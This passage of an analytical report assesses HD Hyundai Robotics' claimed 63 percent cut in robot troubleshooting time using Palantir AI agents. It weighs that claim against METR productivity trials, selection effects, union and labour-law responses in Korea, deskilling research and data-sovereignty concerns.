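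In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst who writes as TFD estimates that AI saved 6 percent of the time for the whole group and 12 percent for tasks on which developers had expected it to help a lot. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25 percent faster, but that figure probably reflects luck in part, since it is the highest among 57 developers.

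This research has focused on programmers and office staff, and covers few robot engineers or factory technicians. Programming is the closest match, since robot engineers also correct code that someone else may have written years earlier. But programmers can usually test a change in seconds, without travelling to a factory.

The table gives the main results as changes in time. For customer support, resolving 15 percent more problems per hour means spending 13 percent less time on each problem.

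| What was timed | Change | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Days to solve a robot problem, HD Hyundai Robotics | −63% | Before and after |
| Finding and reviewing crash-test cases | −90% | Before and after |
| Response time in car maintenance | −42% | Before and after |
| Work per customer-support problem | −13% | Workers with and without the tool |
| Programming tasks, early 2025 | +19% | Random assignment |
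| Programming tasks from August 2025, returning developers | −18% | Random assignment |
| Programming tasks from August 2025, new developers | −4% | Random assignment |

### Why manufacturers report larger gains

Companies often time the part of a job that AI does best, so their figures can be larger than the saving across the whole job. If crash-safety engineers spend a fifth of their week finding and reviewing old cases, a 90 percent cut in that time frees 18 percent of the week. A 90 percent cut would have to apply to 70 percent of a job to shorten the whole job by 63 percent.

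In software development, a productivity gain at one step can shrink before it reaches the finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 percent, but the number of projects they started by only 50 percent and the amount of software they released by only 30 percent. App stores received more releases, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

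Human review can account for part of this loss. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms introduced AI agents, code reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. HD Hyundai Robotics could have the same problem if its agents produce proposals faster than engineers can check them.

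However, this explanation fits Hyundai Motor's 90 percent figure better than HD Hyundai Robotics' 63 percent, because HD Hyundai Robotics probably timed each problem from start to finish. That makes its result more impressive than a similar cut in search time alone.

Companies also tend to use AI first on work where they expect it to help. TFD's estimates suggest that this choice can matter a good deal, because the saving doubled on tasks that developers had picked in advance. The average saving from a company's first project is therefore likely to be higher than the company would get from using AI everywhere.

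Companies also choose which results to publish. Suppose 100 companies try AI agents, and the share of working time they save follows a bell curve with an average of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. About a third of the companies would become slower. If only the five most successful ones issued a press release, the published savings would average about 60 percent. Even if all five measured correctly, a company reading their press releases should expect savings closer to 10 percent.

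Researchers have a similar problem, because surprising results attract more attention than dull ones. METR's finding of a 19 percent slowdown became famous partly because hardly anyone had predicted it. But researchers who run a trial usually report the average result whatever it is, while a company can say nothing about a project that failed.

Some of the improvement in a before-and-after comparison can come from earlier data work rather than AI, as may have happened at HD Hyundai Robotics. Hyundai Motor began its digital overhaul in 2019 and later connected its data from research, production, quality and sales. Having the crash-test records in one place may account for some of the time its engineers save.

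### Whether the trials are out of date

The controlled studies have a serious weakness too, because the AI they tested is old. The customer-support tool was several generations old when the study appeared in 2025, and the programmers in METR's first trial used models that are now well over a year old.

A more recent experiment suggests how much a newer model can change the result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so changing the model alone cut the time by 45 percent.

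This was a small test of one task, and nobody worked without AI, so it does not show the total benefit of either model. The task resembles robot troubleshooting in that a computer can measure running time after every attempt, just as it can measure a robot's cycle time in a simulator. AI agents tend to do well when they can try many versions and keep the best one. They would have a harder time with a rare fault, such as a box that slips once in 500 lifts.

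METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. That is equivalent to 67 percent less time per task, close to HD Hyundai Robotics' 63 percent. But the median estimates of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high as without AI. People use some of the extra speed to make things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard where a simple chart would have been enough.

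The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's staff, who knew that programmers in the earlier trial had overestimated their gains, reported the smallest improvement of any group.

Records of actual work also suggest that AI speeds up tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that in January 2026, seven members of its technical staff finished the tasks they did with the coding agent Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast. Its author believes their true productivity gain was substantially lower, because doing some tasks ten times as fast doesn't create ten times as much value.

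Even the newest models can fall short when they have to do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. HD Hyundai's agents have an easier job in one respect, since an engineer refines their proposals. A proposal that is mostly right can still save hours if the engineer catches the errors.

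The older trials probably understate what an agent of late 2026 can do with a robot program. A good one could plausibly halve the time an engineer spends reading files and comparing simulations. The trials also measured working time, so they are a poor test of a figure in calendar days. Compared with their results, 63 percent looks high as a saving in engineers' hours, but they provide much less evidence about whether customers got their robots fixed in 7.9 days.

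### Effects on whole companies

If savings of 40 to 90 percent were typical, they should eventually show up in companies' profits. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, however small, and that share was flat.

There are innocent explanations for this. Operating profit moves with prices, wages and demand, which can easily hide a small saving. AI also costs money, and companies may use the time they save to improve their service without charging more for it. Many employees did not use AI until recently. Morikawa (2026), in *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that 34 percent of workers in the Japanese machinery industry used AI in their jobs at the end of 2025. If each of them saved 15 percent of their working time, the industry would save only about 5 percent of its total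 working time.

Maintenance teams report a similar gap between using AI and getting better results. In *AI Goes Mainstream on the Factory Floor* (2026), Chris Turlica, who runs the maintenance software company MaintainX, writes that 58 percent of the teams surveyed already used AI and 75 percent reported measurable value in less than six months. But 79 percent said that unplanned downtime had stayed the same or got worse over the past year. If the 58 and 79 percent figures come from the same sample of teams, at least 64 percent of those using AI reported no reduction in downtime.

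These teams might have done even worse without AI, for example because their machines were older or they had lost experienced staff. Still, Turlica's company sells software to maintenance teams, so it has little reason to make the results look disappointing.

HD Hyundai Robotics' accounts can't yet help settle the matter. Its loss for the first nine months of 2026 covers at most two months of using the agents, and the full-year figures will cover at most five. The 2027 accounts will be the first to cover a full year of use, and a reduction of more than half in programming costs would be large enough to look for in them.

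## What changes for the engineers and their know-how

Until now, HD Hyundai Robotics' field engineers have programmed, installed and commissioned robots. The company wants to train them as "on-site solution experts", a job that 홍 describes as identifying the problem and using AI to find the best answer.

### The new role

The customer with the palletising robot from the earlier examples complains that it is slow. An engineer who accepts that diagnosis will look for faster moves, but the conveyor limits the saving to 2 seconds per cycle. An engineer who asks how many pallets the customer needs per shift might recommend a faster conveyor instead. An agent that reads only robot programs would be unlikely to suggest that.

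The new role resembles that of Palantir's forward-deployed engineers. Ko quotes Ahn, the chief technology officer, on plans to broaden the company's "physical AI solutions business", and an engineer already in the plant is well placed to spot what else the customer might buy. Customers may welcome this, but it gives the engineer a reason to prefer problems that HD Hyundai's products can solve.

The company has not disclosed how many engineers it will train, what it will teach them, how long the training will last, or whether their pay will change. It also has not said whether engineers must take the role, or who will do the old work that remains, such as installing the robots and running new programs at reduced speed.

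### What the companies say about jobs

Song Young-hoon, who heads solution development at HD Hyundai Robotics, says robots are meant to extend what skilled workers can do, not replace them. He was talking about shipyard welding in an interview with 류. At HD Hyundai's yard in Ulsan, one worker with a tablet runs two or three robots at once and steps in when something goes wrong. A small robot for narrow spaces does about four times as much work in a day as a person.

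If that rate holds when one worker runs two or three of these robots, the worker does the welding of 8 to 12 people. That extends the worker's abilities, but it also means the yard needs far fewer welders for the same amount of welding. Song said there already aren't enough welders, because training one takes years, the current ones are getting older, and few young people are replacing them. He called keeping the business going with fewer people the more pressing task.

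More than 500 skilled workers retire from the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries every year, Shin Sang-beom, an executive there, told reporters in Ulsan on 5 November. The company plans to go from about 260 robots to nearly 3,000 by 2030 and to raise productivity by at least 30 percent with its current number of staff. Shin said workers had worried about their jobs at first but now found the work easier.

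The retirements are good evidence that skilled people need to be replaced. But the promise about jobs depends on orders. If the yard's output stayed level, a 30 percent gain in productivity would let it manage with 23 percent fewer workers. The report that workers are happier comes from a manager.

Neither executive offered evidence about robot engineers. A shortage of welders doesn't prove a shortage of people who can program robots, and HD Hyundai Robotics has published nothing on its engineers' ages, its vacancies, or how long a new engineer takes to train.

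The company's growth is a better reason to think the engineers' jobs are safe. At the pace of the first nine months, it would make about 8,700 robots in 2026, 91 percent more than in 2025. If the engineers' workload grew as fast and the agents halved the hours per job, the company would need only about 5 percent fewer engineers. But much of their work is probably on robots already in factories, and the number of those robots grows more slowly than production, so the need for engineers could fall further.

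Chad Wahlquist of Palantir went further than Song at the company's Seoul event on 22 October. He said that customers who had adopted AI were hiring more people, and that more of them had asked Palantir for help with recruitment over the previous six months. In his view, helping one employee do ten times as much is worth far more than replacing one.

He named no customers and gave no figures. Companies that ask Palantir for help with recruitment may well want people who can use its software, and a company can hire ten such people while cutting thirty other jobs. Growing companies also tend to both hire more and buy more software, so the hiring may have little to do with AI. If every employee really did ten times as much, the company would need ten times as much work to keep them all busy.

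Wahlquist's argument is more plausible where high costs have held back demand. A small factory may do without a robot because programming it costs too much. If the agents made programming much cheaper, HD Hyundai Robotics might sell to many such factories and need more engineers to serve them. Checking whether this happens would take a few years of sales and staffing figures.

### What Korean unions have asked for

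The coverage of the Palantir agents quotes no union. The nearest evidence comes from HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, where union members accepted a new deal on pay and working conditions on 27 October. In the deal, the company and union agreed to sign a special agreement on industrial transition in response to automation and digitalisation in shipbuilding, as 이 reported in *HD현대중공업, 5개월 만에 임단협 타결···기본급 12만원 인상* (2026). Of the 7,724 members who voted, 55 percent were in favour. The deal also included a pay rise and bonuses, so the narrow result is weak evidence of what members think of robots.

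Unions in the car industry have been more confrontational. *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼”* (김, 2026) reports that in January the union at Hyundai Motor, which is not part of HD Hyundai, said it would not accept a single Atlas humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics without an agreement with management.

Two weeks later, Yang Kyung-soo, who chairs the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, took a softer line. He said the unions wanted enough time for discussion and did not mean to hold back technology, according to 이's *민주노총 “현대차 아틀라스, 무조건 반대는 아니다…충분한 숙의 필요”* (2026). In June, the confederation's metalworkers threatened to hold a general strike on 15 July. Their demands included job guarantees during the move to AI and the right of subcontractors' workers to bargain with the main company, according to 이데일리's *총파업 불 지피는 완성차 노조…"로봇 도입에 고용 보장하라"* (2026).

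These disputes are mainly about robots that could take over production work. Field engineers, however, get work from every robot sold, so the threat to them is an agent that reduces the work per robot.

Korean law gives unions some say in this. An amended union law, in force since 10 March 2026, widened the range of management decisions that can lead to a labour dispute. The lawyer 김 (2026) explains the Ministry of Employment and Labor's 3 September guidance in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나*. Employers don't have to bargain over the decision to adopt AI, but they may have to bargain over its consequences, such as reassignments, job security and working hours, once there is a concrete plan and a change in working conditions is objectively foreseeable, not merely possible.

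HD Hyundai Robotics has announced new duties for its engineers but has not given dates, numbers or shifts. A union could argue that this is already a foreseeable change, while the company could reply that the plan is still too vague. The law also covers companies that in practice control the working conditions of another firm's staff. If HD Hyundai's software directly set the tasks and hours of engineers at a partner firm, HD Hyundai might have to bargain with them too.

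Some labour activists object to the transfer of knowledge itself. In October, 홍 (2026) called on the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions to resist "digital Taylorism" in *민주노총, '사회적 대화 참여'가 아니라 '전략 없음'이 문제다!*. The term is named after Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who studied how workers did their jobs so that managers could set the method and pace.

The comparison is plausible, because Song told 류 that HD Hyundai wants to multiply each skilled welder's abilities while depending less on skilled welders. Recording know-how protects the company when experienced workers retire. But an engineer who is the only one who can fix a certain fault can ask for more money, and loses that advantage once the fix is in a database.

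The labour researcher 오민규 argued in November that it is workers who make AI work and bear its risks. That probably applies to the robot engineers, since each correction they make to a proposal could improve later proposals. In their customer-support study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond asked whether companies should pay workers for the data that trains such tools. HD Hyundai Robotics hasn't said whether it does.

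### Whether novices learn from recorded expertise

Song expects less experienced workers to reach a reasonable standard with a robot's help. He cited no study, but the customer-support research supports the general idea, because new and less skilled workers gained most from the AI tool. They also seem to have learned from it, since workers who had used it still handled chats faster during outages of the tool than they had before they got it.

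A more recent experiment was less encouraging. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They then scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library, while those without AI scored 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding faults in code), the part of programming closest to a robot engineer's work.

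Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score much better than those who let it do the work. But the groups were small, and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have been more likely to ask for explanations.

The two studies may be compatible. Customer-support workers deal with similar problems many times a day and soon see how the customer reacts to an answer. A robot engineer has fewer cases and may wait weeks to learn whether a fix has held, and so has less opportunity to learn from the agent's proposals through repetition.

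Recorded expertise can also mislead a novice. In the invented palletising example, the agent's proposal included a warning that boxes had slipped at 1.4 metres per second on a robot with the same suction cups. A novice might conclude that these cups never work above that speed, while an experienced engineer would ask whether the cups at the other site were worn or the boxes dusty. Unless the record includes the cause as well as the speed, the novice learns a rule that may be wrong instead of something useful for other robots.

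### Whether reviewers can still find faults themselves

Experienced people can lose a skill when they stop using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients during the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent during the three months after.

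Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a drop within months is worrying. But the study was not a randomised trial, and other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the decline. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from working out why a robot drops boxes.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine cases, which leaves people with the hardest ones and takes away the practice they need to solve them.

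An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an engineer needed 200 diagnoses to become an expert and made 40 a year, so becoming an expert took five years. With an agent, the same engineer handles 80 problems a year, but the agent finds the cause in 90 percent of them. The engineer then diagnoses only 8 problems a year and would need 25 years to become an expert.

The company could reserve a fifth of the problems for engineers to solve without an agent. An engineer would then make about 22 diagnoses a year and become an expert in nine years. If the reserved problems took 21.5 days each and the others 7.9, the average would rise to 10.6 days. But if the company chose the reserved problems at random, it could also use them as the comparison group in a trial to measure how much time the agents save.

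HD Hyundai Robotics could reasonably argue that some routine skills are no longer worth keeping. Few engineers need to calculate an arm's path by hand now that simulators do it, and a better agent may one day make fewer diagnostic mistakes than any engineer. Knowing how to find faults at the robot will probably stay useful for longer, because many factories keep outside software off their networks, so an engineer there may have no agent to ask.

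The repair records could also become less reliable. The agents can draw on old repairs because engineers worked out what was wrong. If engineers mostly approve proposals in future, the database will gradually fill with the agents' own fixes, including wrong ones that nobody noticed. Labelling each diagnosis as an engineer's or an agent's would let the company check for this.

### Who controls the know-how

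When HD Hyundai Robotics puts repairs and programs into Palantir's software, its knowledge ends up in several places. The company has not described its set-up, so the last column of this table is an estimate of what would happen if it changed supplier.

| Part of the know-how | Where it is | If the company leaves Palantir |
|---|---|---|
| Robot programs | Robots, backups and probably Foundry | The company keeps its copies. |
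| Service records | Original databases and probably Foundry | The company can take the data with it. |
| Links between records, and rules for approving changes | Ontology | Someone has to rebuild most of them. |
| The agents' instructions, tools and tests | AIP | Someone has to adapt or rewrite them. |
| Judgement about unusual faults | Engineers | It stays if the engineers do and keep practising. |

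Palantir argues for sovereignty so that companies can use AI without giving away what they know. Wahlquist said in Seoul that Korean companies should keep the expertise they have built up over many years rather than hand it to AI laboratories or other firms. Customers keep their data and choose their own model. His colleague Akshay Krishnaswamy expects more companies to train models for their own work. He sees an opening for Korea because AI still does little for manufacturing.

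HD Hyundai Robotics can switch models if one becomes too expensive or a better one comes out, which is an advantage over sending every robot program to one AI laboratory. But this doesn't make it easier to leave Palantir. If moving to another platform would cost 3 billion won and the next contract ran for three years, Palantir could charge up to 1 billion won a year more than an equally good rival before HD Hyundai Robotics would save money by leaving.

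HD Hyundai has some bargaining power because Palantir would not want to lose a customer it showcases to other manufacturers. But so much of the group now uses the software that dropping it entirely would be a very large project.

Know-how can also spread without any data leaving the company, because Palantir's forward-deployed engineers help shape its core products. If they learn at HD Hyundai Robotics that an agent should always check the sensor before it shortens a delay, that idea could end up in a tool that another robot maker buys. A contract can forbid copying files, but keeping engineers from using what they remember is much harder. HD Hyundai Robotics could still gain overall, because it would also benefit from lessons learned at other companies.

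HD Hyundai's customers also have an interest in this, because a robot program can reveal how fast a car plant runs and how its machines work together. The reports don't mention whether customers agreed to having their programs in Palantir's software.

Another objection concerns the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities, with a valid legal order, demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction holds or controls, even if the servers are in another country. According to 오, Wahlquist dismissed this worry. He said that Palantir has no control over customers' data, and that Korean customers can run its software on their own premises, in their own cloud, or in a cloud that the Korean government has certified. By his reasoning, foreign authorities would have no claim to the data.

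The reply is strong if HD Hyundai runs the software on its own servers, holds the encryption keys, and limits what Palantir's staff can see. It is weaker if Palantir operates the system or a US cloud company owns the servers, because the Act's reach depends on who controls the data, so storing it in Korea may not protect it. The companies have not said which arrangement the robot business uses. American investigators are unlikely to want a palletising program, though they might be more interested in records from a shipyard that builds warships.

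Keeping the data in Korea would also not help if the US government restricted which software or updates American companies may supply abroad. HD Hyundai Robotics could prepare for such restrictions, or for a dispute over price, by regularly exporting its programs, repairs and the reasons for each change in a format that other software can read. Once a year, a few engineers could try to solve some old cases using only that copy.
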